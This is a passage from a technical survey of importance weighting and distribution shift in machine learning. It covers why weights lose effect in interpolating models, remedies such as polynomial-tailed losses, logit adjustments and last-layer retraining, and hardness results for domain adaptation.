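Zhai and colleagues prove that this pattern is general for wide networks with squared loss. If the regularized network's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most a constant times √ε, plus a term that vanishes as the width grows. A penalty therefore can't change the predictions much unless it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. On the six digits, the three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 10 led them to different solutions but kept the training loss above zero.

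With logistic loss, the corresponding theorem compares the regularized network with the maximum-margin classifier of the linear approximation. The two agree on the label of any input to which that classifier gives an output larger in size than

C / √(−log 2ε)

for some constant C. This threshold falls very slowly. Reducing ε from 1% to less than one in 12 million only halves it. Inputs near the boundary are outside the guarantee, and these may include many of the minority examples that the weights were meant to help.

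All these theorems describe training that runs for a very long time without early stopping. The network results also assume that the network stays close to its linear approximation, but ordinary networks change their internal features considerably as they learn.

Dropping examples also violates the condition that weights approach positive values, because it sets their weights to zero. In the opening problem, any positive weight on the negative example, even one in a million, eventually leads to (0, 1, −1). But if the weight is exactly zero, training ends at (½, ½, 0), and the prediction for that example is 0.5 instead of −1. This may help explain why dynamic importance weighting helped much more with noisy labels, where some of the correct weights are close to zero, than under label shift, where all are clearly positive.

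### Why larger models can do worse on minority groups

If weighted and unweighted training lead to the same solution, the quality of that solution still matters. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes with weights that give every group the same total weight. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the training images in its worst group and 25.6% of the test images. Larger networks had no training error, but their worst-group test error was above 60%. On Waterbirds, the model with the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, used only 90 random combinations of image features. Models large enough to fit every example had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. The average error fell as models got larger on both datasets. Without weights, the worst-group error was high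 at every size.

They attribute this to how much a model has to memorize. An interpolating model can rely on any rule as long as it memorizes the exceptions, and gradient descent tends to find solutions that require less memorization. In the set of 1,000 cow and penguin images, the background rule has 100 exceptions and the shape rule, which is 85% accurate, has 150. The background rule therefore requires less memorization, and the weights do not change the number of exceptions to either rule.

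Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues study a linear model with one stable feature, one spurious feature and a very large number of noise features. Each example's noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise of every other example, so the model can correct its output on one example by adding a multiple of that example's noise to its parameters, with almost no effect on other inputs. If the noise has squared length s², raising an example's margin by r adds r²/s² to the squared size of the parameters. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest parameters that give every example a margin of at least 1, so it keeps the total squared size added by these corrections low.

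In the cow and penguin example, we code shape and background as 1 or −1. We assume that the two are independent within each animal class and that s² is far below the number of images. Using only the shape requires a squared norm of 510/s², and using only the background requires 360/s². The solution with the smallest norm uses both, with a coefficient of 0.37 on shape and 0.59 on background. When the two disagree, the prediction follows the background because its coefficient is larger, so the model misclassifies essentially every new cow on snow and penguin on grass that has a clear shape. It also misclassifies those with a misleading shape, because both features then indicate the wrong animal. Its accuracy on these two minority groups is therefore close to zero, for any positive weights.

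The weights are ineffective because the model can memorize. Without the noise features, the same model can't memorize anything, and weighted training gives the background a coefficient of zero. The model then classifies about 85% of the images in every group correctly.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison. The squared size of a solution based on the spurious feature grows with the number of minority examples, while that of one based on the stable feature grows with the total number of examples. In their main theorem, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, whereas a weighted model without noise features can stay below one quarter. The theorem assumes extreme conditions, with at most one minority example in every 2,001 training examples and very little noise in the spurious feature.

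The simulations show the same pattern under milder conditions. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. With groups of equal size, or with no signal in the spurious features, the largest models did best. Large size is therefore a problem in combination with a small minority and a spurious feature that is more reliable than the stable one.

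### Discarding majority examples

Undersampling the majority groups changes how much each rule has to memorize:

| Training set | Exceptions to the background rule | Exceptions to the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 images | 100 | 150 |
| 50 images from each group | 100 | 30 |

In the linear model with noise features, the coefficient on the background falls from 0.59 to zero, and the one on shape rises from 0.37 to 0.7. The model still memorizes the exceptions, but its accuracy on new images is now about 85% in every group. Weighting and undersampling both aim to balance the groups, but undersampling removes points that would otherwise constrain the maximum-margin classifier.

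Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues undersampled CelebA, keeping only 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best weighted model trained on the full dataset, a small network. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Undersampling also reversed the effect of model size on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data, where larger models now had lower worst-group error.

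Byrd and Lipton's experiments also support this. When they removed some of the cats or dogs from the training set, the network labelled more test images as the class that was now more common. Weighting the loss did not undo this shift and had no lasting effect on the network.

Throwing away 96.6% of a dataset may sacrifice little in some problems, because the number of minority examples limits what any method can achieve, as the lower bounds of Chatterji and colleagues showed. Undersampling requires group labels for the training data, and it leaves very little to train on when a minority group has only a few dozen examples. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training images, so a balanced set contains only 224 of the original 4,795. Other remedies keep all the data and change the loss, stop training early, or retrain only the last layer of a network. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies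 last-layer retraining. The retrained layer can be too small to fit every example, in which case the weights affect the solution again.

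## What restores the effect of weights

Weights lose their effect when a model can fit every training example and its margins can grow without limit. A strong penalty on the parameters or a short training run prevents the perfect fit. Other remedies allow a perfect fit but change the loss so that the solution depends on the weights. Another remedy is to retrain only the network's last layer on balanced data.

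### Strong regularization and early stopping

Image networks usually train with a weak L2 penalty. Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50 in their group DRO experiments. The usual penalty strength for this network is 0.0001, and it still fits every training image. They raised the strength to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. In separate runs, they kept the usual penalty and stopped training after a few epochs. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

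| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, perfect fit | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On CelebA, neither group DRO nor the strong penalty helped alone, but together they more than doubled worst-group accuracy. A model that cannot fit all its training data has to make some errors, and ERM makes them in the small groups, where they raise the average loss least. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the training images in its worst group correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO was accurate on new images too. Average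 accuracy for group DRO with the strong penalty was between 0.7 and 4.1 percentage points lower than for ERM at the usual settings.

The right form of regularization depends on the model. A stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked. Even with a strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. This term is larger for smaller groups, so group DRO gives them more weight. The change raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

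Fixed weights benefit from regularization too. Sagawa and colleagues drew training examples from every group with equal probability, which has the same effect on average as weighting by inverse group size. They chose each method's penalty and stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
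| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, fixed weights achieved most of what group DRO did. On MultiNLI, they did slightly worse than training without weights, apparently because they overemphasized one rare group at the expense of the others.

Byrd and Lipton's objection, that the strength of an L2 penalty has no obvious connection with the target distribution, still applies. Early stopping has the same problem. In the earlier example with one point at 1 and another at −1, the position of the boundary depends on when training stops, and the weight doesn't determine when to stop. In practice, practitioners choose the penalty strength or stopping time using validation data. This connects the choice to the target distribution, but someone has to label the groups in the validation data, and the weights alone no longer determine the balance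 between groups.

### A loss with a heavier tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the tail of the loss, meaning its shape at large margins. Logistic loss falls exponentially there, so a weight w only shifts the margin by log w. They replace the tail with a power of the margin m:

loss(m) = 1/(m − β + 1)^α for m ≥ β

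Below β, any decreasing function will do if it joins the tail smoothly and keeps the whole loss convex. In their experiments, β is 1 and the lower part is a rescaled logistic loss, so the loss at margins above 1 is simply 1/m^α. A weight now acts differently, because

w/m^α = 1/(m/w^(1/α))^α

With α = 1, a weight of 5 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 5. This effect is as strong at a margin of 100 as at a margin of 2.

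For linear models and separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that the direction of the parameters approaches the unit vector that minimizes

Σ wᵢ/mᵢ^α

where mᵢ is the margin that this vector gives example i, and all margins must be positive. The solution depends on the weights, but not on the starting point, on β or on the lower part of the loss. For the two points at 1 and −1, the minimum occurs where the ratio of the two margins is w^(1/(α + 2)). With w = 5 and α = 1, this is the cube root of 5, or 1.71, and the boundary settles at −0.26. With an exponential tail, it would return to 0. As α increases, the ratio approaches 1, which is the maximum-margin solution.

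### Why the weight has to be cubed

Because of the cube root, ordinary importance weights are too weak for this loss. Inputs with very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, like the two points in the example, so for α = 1 each training example contributes to the parameters in proportion to the cube root of its weight. If the majority class has τ times as many examples as the minority, each minority example must contribute τ times as much for the two classes to contribute equally, which requires a weight of τ³. With ten times as many cats as dogs, each dog needs a weight of 1,000 instead of 10.

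Wang and colleagues prove a precise version for two classes whose inputs scatter around perpendicular centres, with equal numbers of each class in the test data. If α = 1 and the minority weight is between τ³/2 and 2τ³, then with high probability the test error is at most

exp(−c · n · ‖μ‖⁴/(τ · d))

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of dimensions, ‖μ‖ the distance of each centre from the origin and c a constant. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 once τ exceeds a constant times √n · ‖μ‖²/√d. The bound comes entirely from the minority class, at least a quarter of which the classifier gets wrong. There are cases in which both results apply and the error of the weighted classifier shrinks to zero as the problem grows, while that of the maximum-margin classifier stays above 1/8.

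The theorems apply only when d is larger than a constant times n³. Wang and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 examples in a million dimensions, where the class centres were closer together than the theorem's conditions allow. A weight of τ³ still gave the lowest error at every imbalance they tried, and at τ = 10.1 it made the errors on the two classes nearly equal. The plain weight τ also did well when the imbalance was small.

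### Experiments with the polynomial tail

Wang and colleagues tested the loss on two image problems, with ten random seeds for each setting. In the first, they trained on all 5,000 cats but only 500 of the dogs in CIFAR-10, and tested on 1,000 of each. In the second, they trained on 2% of the CelebA training set, with groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images, and tested on 180 images from each group. They used no regularization and continued training after the networks fitted every training image. They compared the loss with the standard cross-entropy loss, which is the general form of logistic loss. The table gives average test accuracy in percent for α = 1.

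| Dataset and weights | Cross-entropy, perfect fit | Polynomial tail, perfect fit | Cross-entropy, early stopping | Polynomial tail, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 60.5 | 56.4 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, importance weights | 57.8 | 60.4 | 62.5 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10, weights to the power 1.5 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 61.2 | 63.5 |
| CelebA, none | 79.6 | 78.5 | – | – |
| CelebA, importance weights | 79.3 | 80.7 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
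| CelebA, squared weights | 78.7 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

When models fit the training data perfectly, weights did not improve results with cross-entropy, but they clearly helped with the polynomial-tailed loss, and stronger weights helped more. Without weights, the polynomial-tailed loss did worse than cross-entropy on both datasets, so the heavier tail has no advantage of its own. Early stopping worked at least as well. With it, weighted cross-entropy came within half a point of the best perfectly fitted model on CIFAR-10 and beat the best one on CelebA by more than two points.

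Wang and colleagues also tuned α and the power of the weights. The best settings, α = 2 and cubed weights, gave the polynomially tailed loss 67.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, over nine points more than weighted cross-entropy and almost seven more than unweighted cross-entropy. The argument about perpendicular inputs suggests the fourth power for α = 2, but they tried no power above the third.

The main alternative to the polynomial tail was the vector-scaling loss, which shifts and rescales a network's outputs by class. With settings from around the originally suggested range, this loss scored 58.6%. After a wider search of settings, it scored 69.3%, two points more than the polynomial tail. On CelebA the two were about equal, at 82.6% and 82.4%.

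Average accuracy hides a weakness on the smallest groups. The tuned polynomial loss, which responds to weights, was 53.3% accurate on its worst CelebA group, compared with 43.1% for weighted cross-entropy, 51.3% for vector scaling, and 72.1% for undersampling, though the undersampling result had a standard error of 8.6 points. Combining the polynomial tail with group DRO gave the best average accuracy, 86.7%, but its worst-group accuracy of 66.5% was still below that of undersampling.

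### Additive and multiplicative logit adjustments

A logit is a classifier's raw output, before it becomes a probability. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, introduced the vector-scaling loss to combine two ways of adjusting logits. For two classes, the loss on an example with margin m is

ω · log(1 + e^ι · e^(−Δm))

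where the weight ω, the additive adjustment ι and the multiplicative adjustment Δ each depend on the example's class. At large margins this is close to

ω · e^ι · e^(−Δm)

so an additive adjustment is just another weight, and its effect disappears in the same way. The multiplicative adjustment scales the margin itself, so its effect does not shrink as the margins grow.

Kini and colleagues prove this for linear models on separable data. As the limit on the size of the parameters rises, the best direction approaches that of a cost-sensitive maximum-margin classifier, which requires a margin of at least δ on the minority class and at least 1 on the majority class. Here δ is Δ for the majority divided by Δ for the minority. Neither ω nor ι affects the result. For the points at 1 and −1, setting Δ to 0.5 for the positive example and 1 for the negative one gives δ = 2. The positive example's margin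 is then twice the negative example's, and the boundary is at −1/3.

The multiplicative adjustment reduces the influence of minority examples early in training. When all outputs are still zero, each example's influence on the first step is proportional to ω · Δ, so a Δ of 0.5 for the minority class halves it. A higher additive adjustment ι for that class counteracts this, which is why Kini and colleagues use both. On a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, a model trained with the multiplicative loss had fitted only about 93% of the training images after 200 epochs. With an additive adjustment as well, it had fitted 97% and had higher test accuracy. After 300 epochs, accuracy on balanced test data was almost the same with and without the additive adjustment, as the theorem would suggest.

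For group shift, each combination of label and background gets its own adjustments. Kini and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds for 300 epochs, with ten runs for each loss.

| Loss | Worst-group accuracy (%) | With group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Additive adjustment | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| Multiplicative adjustment | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| Both | 76.7 | 78.9 |

The standard deviations are between 1 and 2.6 points, so the multiplicative adjustment made a real difference and the additive one may have made none. Kini and colleagues did not tune the size of the adjustments in this experiment.

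In Wang and colleagues' comparison on cats and dogs, however, the tuned additive loss reached 66.9%, while the tuned multiplicative loss reached 60.2%, about the same as unweighted cross-entropy. At large margins, the best additive setting is equivalent to weighting a dog a million times as heavily as a cat. That shifts the relative margins by 14, which can still matter in a network that has only just fitted its training data. The result need not contradict the theorem, which describes the end of a very long training run, because real networks may stop well before then.

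### Margin control

Changing the loss can also help, even without weights. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study perception tasks, where the stable feature fully determines the label and a shortcut such as the background adds no information. They show that on a linear task, ordinary training can still produce a model that depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, because training favors the largest possible margin. This happens even when the model has fewer parameters than there are examples.

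One remedy, margin control, uses losses that favour equal margins on all examples. Suppose an animal's shape always gives the right answer, and a linear model puts a coefficient of 0.6 on shape and 0.4 on background, both coded as 1 or −1. The margin is 1.0 for animals on their usual background and 0.2 for animals on the other background. The two margins are equal only if the background coefficient is zero.

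Puli and colleagues report that margin control reduced shortcut learning on various vision and language tasks, and argue that it can replace two-stage training methods. But the argument depends on the stable feature being fully reliable. If shape is misleading in 15% of the images, a model that uses only shape has negative margins on those images and positive margins on the rest, so a preference for equal margins no longer favours shape. A model that can memorize individual examples can also even out its margins that way, while still using the background.

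### Retraining only the last layer

*Last-layer retraining* starts from the observation that networks trained by ERM often learn the stable feature as well as the spurious one, and that the final layer merely relies on the wrong one. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) therefore proposes Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

1. Train a network by ERM on all the data, without weights or group labels.
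2. Discard its last layer, which turns the learned features into a prediction.
3. Take a much smaller dataset in which every group is equally common, and compute the features of each example with the rest of the network.
4. Fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression.

Despite its name, the method doesn't have to weight any examples, because the second dataset is already balanced. It is a form of undersampling that affects only the last layer. The majority examples still help the network learn its features, but they no longer influence how much the prediction relies on each feature. The method adds little computation, since logistic regression on fixed features is fast. The main added requirement is a set of examples with group labels that includes enough of the rarest group.

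The method can only use features that reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that a network may discard important attributes in earlier layers. If the shape of a bird's beak has been lost this way, no choice of last-layer coefficients can recover it. Hameed et al. instead select features from all the layers and retrain a classifier on them, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) also examines the features by mapping which parts of an image activate individual neurons.

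### Whitening the features

Even if the features contain what is needed, the new last layer may rely on the wrong ones. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. A linear probe is a linear model fitted to a network's features, such as the new last layer in DFR. The maximum-margin classifier keeps its coefficients as small as possible, so it tends to rely on features with a large scale, which need smaller coefficients. For a margin of 1, a feature with values 5 and −5 needs a coefficient of 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the squared size of the coefficients, while a feature with values 1 and −1 needs a coefficient of 1, which adds 1. An L2 penalty has the same effect, so strong regularization can itself increase reliance on the background if the background accounts for most of the variation in the features.

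Whitening rescales and recombines the features so that each has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. It requires no group labels and little computation. Holstege and colleagues analyse a model with one stable feature, one spurious feature and more noise features than training examples. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and has five times the scale of the stable one, and both contain little noise (a standard deviation of 0.1 before rescaling). In large samples, their formulas give the stable feature a contribution of 0.97 to the prediction and the spurious one 0.02.

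This result depends on the stable feature being almost always right. In their model, the whitened solution has the same coefficients on the two features as a least-squares fit to the training distribution, so it uses the background as far as it helps prediction in training. In the cow and penguin images, where the background is more reliable than the shape, the whitened solution has the same coefficients as the unwhitened model that memorized its exceptions. Whitening corrects a preference for large-scale features, but not one for a spurious feature that is more reliable than the stable feature in training.

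On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary linear probe by 13.5 points. It also helped significantly on CelebA but not on MultiNLI, where the negation words may not be a large-scale feature. When Holstege and colleagues added whitening to DFR, it improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. Whitening lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points when combined with another method, NeuronTune.

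### How much weights can help a model that fits everything

The theorems on polynomial tails and logit adjustments show that the solution can depend on the weights, but not how much a given choice of weights helps. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, derive upper and lower bounds on each group's error that match except for constants. Their linear model has a stable feature, a spurious feature, and normally distributed noise in d dimensions, where d is far larger than the number of examples. The two features agree in the majority group and conflict in the minority group.

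Ordinary weights on the squared loss would have no effect here, so Lai and Muthukumar rescale the labels instead. The model has to output y/Δ exactly, and Δ is smaller for the minority, so minority examples get a larger margin. Their results also apply to the cost-sensitive maximum-margin classifier, and therefore to multiplicative logit adjustments.

If the stable and spurious signals are equally strong, the error of each group behaves like

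exp(−C · k · S²/d)

where S is the total strength of the signals, C is a constant and k depends on the group sizes and the adjustment. Without adjustment, k is the squared size of the group divided by n. If Δ equals each group's share of the data, k is n_maj · n_min/n for both groups. With 190 majority and 10 minority examples, the formulas give these values:

| Training | k for the majority | k for the minority |
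|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 180.5 | 0.5 |
| Δ equal to the group's share | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Undersampling to 10 from each group | 5 | 5 |

The adjustment multiplies k, and with it the exponent, by 19 for the minority and divides both by 19 for the majority. The right kind of weights can therefore greatly help an interpolating model on the minority, but they make it worse on the majority. For both groups, k is now close to the number of minority examples, however many majority examples there are. The advantage over undersampling is again less than a factor of two, and the unspecified constants in the bounds could outweigh it.

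With these values of Δ, the margins of minority examples are n_maj/n_min times as large as those of majority examples. Weights of τ³ with the polynomial tail produce the same ratio. Making the minority margins even larger raises the worst-group error. In simulations with 200 examples and 100,000 dimensions, this error fell as Δ for the minority decreased to the minority's share of the data. Below that, the majority became the worst group and its error kept rising.

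If the spurious signal is absent, the adjustment makes the exponent several times smaller for both groups, according to the same formulas. The model can then learn the same thing from majority and minority examples, so treating them unequally only wastes data. An L2 penalty changes the constants in the bounds but not how the error depends on the group sizes, although a stronger penalty lowered the worst-group error in the simulations. Lai and Muthukumar leave open whether a method whose implicit bias does not favour small coefficients could help the minority while harming the majority less.

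## Shifts that no weights can repair

Weighting can fail even when the model responds to the weights and the training data are unlimited. The target distribution may contain cases that never occur in training, or the relationship between the inputs and the label may change for a reason that nobody recorded.

### Cases missing from the training data

Suppose all 500 cows in the training set stand on grass, while 450 penguins stand on snow and 50 on grass. In the target distribution, each of the four combinations of animal and background makes up a quarter of the images.

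| Image | Training share | Target share | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cow on snow | 0 | 0.25 | none | 0 |
| Penguin on snow | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Penguin on grass | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.25 |

The weighted shares add up to only 0.75. A bigger sample does not help, as it would if the missing cases were just rare. Mixing several training environments does not help either if none of them contains a cow on snow.

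The shape rule is right 85% of the time in every group. Another rule, the snow rule, calls every animal on snow a penguin and goes by shape on grass. The weighted training error is 11.25% for the shape rule and 7.5% for the snow rule, so training selects the snow rule. On the target, the shape rule's error is 15% and the snow rule's is 32.5%. Other positive weights would lead to the same choice, because the two rules agree on grass and every training image on snow shows a penguin.

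In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove that if the training distribution does not cover the whole target and the loss is always positive, the weighted training loss is lower than the target loss for every predictor. The difference is the uncovered part's contribution to the target loss. Estimated weights can hide this gap. For example, the true weights in the table average 0.75 over the training distribution, but kernel mean matching forces its weights to average roughly 1.

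*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes incomplete coverage as typical of many high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning.

### Generalized importance weighting

Fang and colleagues propose adding the missing part back:

target loss = (weighted average training loss) + (uncovered share of the target) × (average loss on the uncovered part)

They call this generalized importance weighting. It requires a labelled sample from the target, which can be much smaller than the training set.

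1. Split the target sample into covered and uncovered examples with a one-class support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary around a single set of data.
2. Use the covered target examples to estimate weights for the training data, by dynamic importance weighting or any other method.
3. Add the uncovered target examples directly to the training, counted according to their share of the target.

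The uncovered examples need labels because the model can't learn those labels from the training data. Suppose someone labels 40 target photographs, and ten of them show cows on snow. Those ten represent a quarter of the target, so each gets a weight of 25, five times the largest weight in the table. The snow rule misclassifies all ten, which raises its estimated error to 32.5%, and training now selects the shape rule. But the model learns about cows on snow from only those ten photographs, and the effective sample size of the combined data is only about 129.

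Fang and colleagues illustrate generalized weighting on a two-by-two grid of squares. The training data fill the two squares on the left, the target data fill all four, and the labelled target sample has one point in each square. Ordinary weighting still finds a good boundary in one version of the problem but fails completely in the other. Generalized weighting works in both. Training on the four target points alone gives unsatisfactory results.

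If the training data cover the whole target, the added term is zero and the method reduces to ordinary weighting. One can therefore use it without knowing whether any cases are missing. This is useful because missing cases are hard to detect. Fang and colleagues note that tests for a difference between two samples give a positive result whenever the distributions differ, whether or not there is a gap in coverage. The split in step 1 can also be wrong. A cow on snow combines a familiar animal with a familiar background, so the boundary might include it among the covered examples.

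### Identical inputs with opposite labels

A change in how the label relates to the inputs can be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. Suppose clinics predict an illness from test strips that turn dark or stay pale. Most brands turn dark when the patient is ill, but one turns dark when the patient is healthy, and nobody recorded which brand each clinic uses.

| | Training clinic | Target A | Target B |
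|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dark strips | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Ill, if the strip is dark | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Ill, if the strip is pale | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Unlabelled strips look the same in target A and target B, so any method that uses only these and labelled patients from the training clinic produces the same predictor for both. That predictor's accuracies on A and B add up to 100%, because the labels are reversed. Predicting illness from a dark strip is 80% accurate on A and 20% on B, and no such method can guarantee more than 50% on both.

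Weighting can even do harm here. Suppose the clinic must treat everyone or no one. In the training data, 44% of patients are ill, so ERM gives the rule "treat no one". Weighting as if the shift were covariate shift gives dark strips weight 1.75 and pale ones 0.5. This raises the weighted share of ill patients to 62%, so weighted training gives the rule "treat everyone". The change raises accuracy from 38% to 62% on target A but lowers it from 62% to 38% on target B. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben David, Lu and colleagues, proves that some pairs of tasks look the same in the available data even though weighting greatly improves learning on one and badly damages it on the other.

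A few labels from the target would usually be enough to tell whether it is A or B. If those are the only possibilities, checking nine target patients and going with the majority identifies the right one about 98% of the time. Knowing how common the illness is in the target would also be enough, since it affects 62% of patients in A and 38% in B.

### A hardness result without any change in the labels

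Learning from unlabelled target data can also be infeasible when the labelling rule stays the same. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove this for covariate shift under assumptions that seem to make the problem easy:

- The set of possible inputs, X, is finite, and the same rule labels them in training and in the target.
- Every input is at least half as likely in training as in the target, so no importance weight exceeds 2.
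- The learner knows a set of predictors that includes one with no errors on the target. This set has VC dimension 1, which means that it can give a single input either label but cannot produce all four labellings of any two inputs.

The learner has s labelled training examples and t unlabelled target inputs. For every finite X, there is such a set of predictors for which no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

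s + t < √[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|]

where |X| is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below 1/2. With ε = δ = 0.1 and 10¹² possible inputs, the limit is about 775,000 examples. For black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, it is about 10¹⁵⁴.

An example that meets these conditions explains the square root. Suppose a random half of all inputs have label 1 and the others have label 0. Training inputs are spread evenly over both halves. Target inputs all come from one half, so the right predictor is either "always 1" or "always 0". The importance weights are 2 on that half and 0 on the other. Anyone who knew them could find the right predictor from one training example with weight 2. Without them, one has to find an input that occurs in both the training sample and the target sample. With 10,000 inputs in each sample and 10¹² possible inputs, the chance of finding one is about 1 in 10,000.

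In this case the right weights exist, but nobody can learn them from a realistic amount of data. Ben-David and Urner also give nearly matching upper bounds for some settings, where most of the required examples can be unlabelled target inputs.

Real labels are not scattered at random, and other assumptions make learning possible. In his slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) points out that ordinary ERM is enough if some predictor in the known set makes no errors on the training distribution. If the weights are at most 2, a predictor with 1% error on the training distribution has at most 2% error on the target. He also bounds the error of predicting each target label from the nearest training input, when nearby inputs usually have the same label. The sampling part of this bound shrinks like m^(−1/(d + 1)) for m examples in d dimensions, so halving it takes 2^(d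 + 1) times as much data. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2026) instead models the learner's uncertainty with a probability distribution over possible problems.

### How often the relationship changes in tabular data

Whether weighting for the inputs is enough depends on which part of the distribution changes in practice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, using five tabular datasets. Three come from the US census, with labels such as whether a person earns at least $50,000, and the other two cover traffic accidents and taxi rides. Most of the shifts are between states or cities.

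*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* splits a drop in accuracy into a part due to the inputs and a part due to the label given the inputs. The method needs labelled data from the target as well as the training distribution, and it compares the two on a shared input distribution. If p and q are the training and target input densities, the shared density is proportional to p(x) · q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is high only where both p and q are. A classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from target inputs provides the weights that make each sample match the shared distribution. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on the training distribution and 70% on the target. On the shared inputs, it is 78% accurate with training labels and 71% with target labels. That seven-point difference is due to the label given the inputs, and the other three points of the drop are due to the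 inputs.

The table gives the results for seven selected pairs, using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

| Training data and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Due to the inputs | Due to the label given the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 11% | 89% |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 18% | 82% |
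| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 38% | 62% |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 40% | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 87% | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 100% | 0% |

Shifts in the inputs dominate only in the last two rows, and Liu and colleagues created the final one artificially by changing the mix of ages within California. Of 169 pairs where accuracy dropped by more than eight points, 87.2% had more than half of the drop attributed to a shift in the label given the inputs. The paper's introduction gives 80%. It also gives 169 as the number of all pairs in the seven settings, so it is unclear how many pairs had large drops. These figures describe pairs where accuracy fell sharply, not a typical pair of states.

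Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain the pattern. In the income example, the differences between California and Puerto Rico were largest for college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. They guessed that language mattered and added English proficiency to the inputs, which reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Including the missing variable made the label's relationship with the inputs much more stable, as covariate-shift weights require. The same variable brought no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota.

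Adding 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data helped more when they were chosen from the group with the largest differences than when they were chosen at random. Finding this group and learning from it both still require labels from the target.

The findings may not apply to images. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the input contains most of what determines the label, and Liu and colleagues expect large changes in the relationship between input and label to be rarer in images. Their data also come only from economics and transport.

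### What inputs explain in replication studies

Replication projects provide a more controlled test, because many laboratories run the same experiment. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two such projects in the social sciences, covering 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they took all the data from one but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education and political views, from the other. They then computed an interval meant to contain the result at the second site and checked whether it did.

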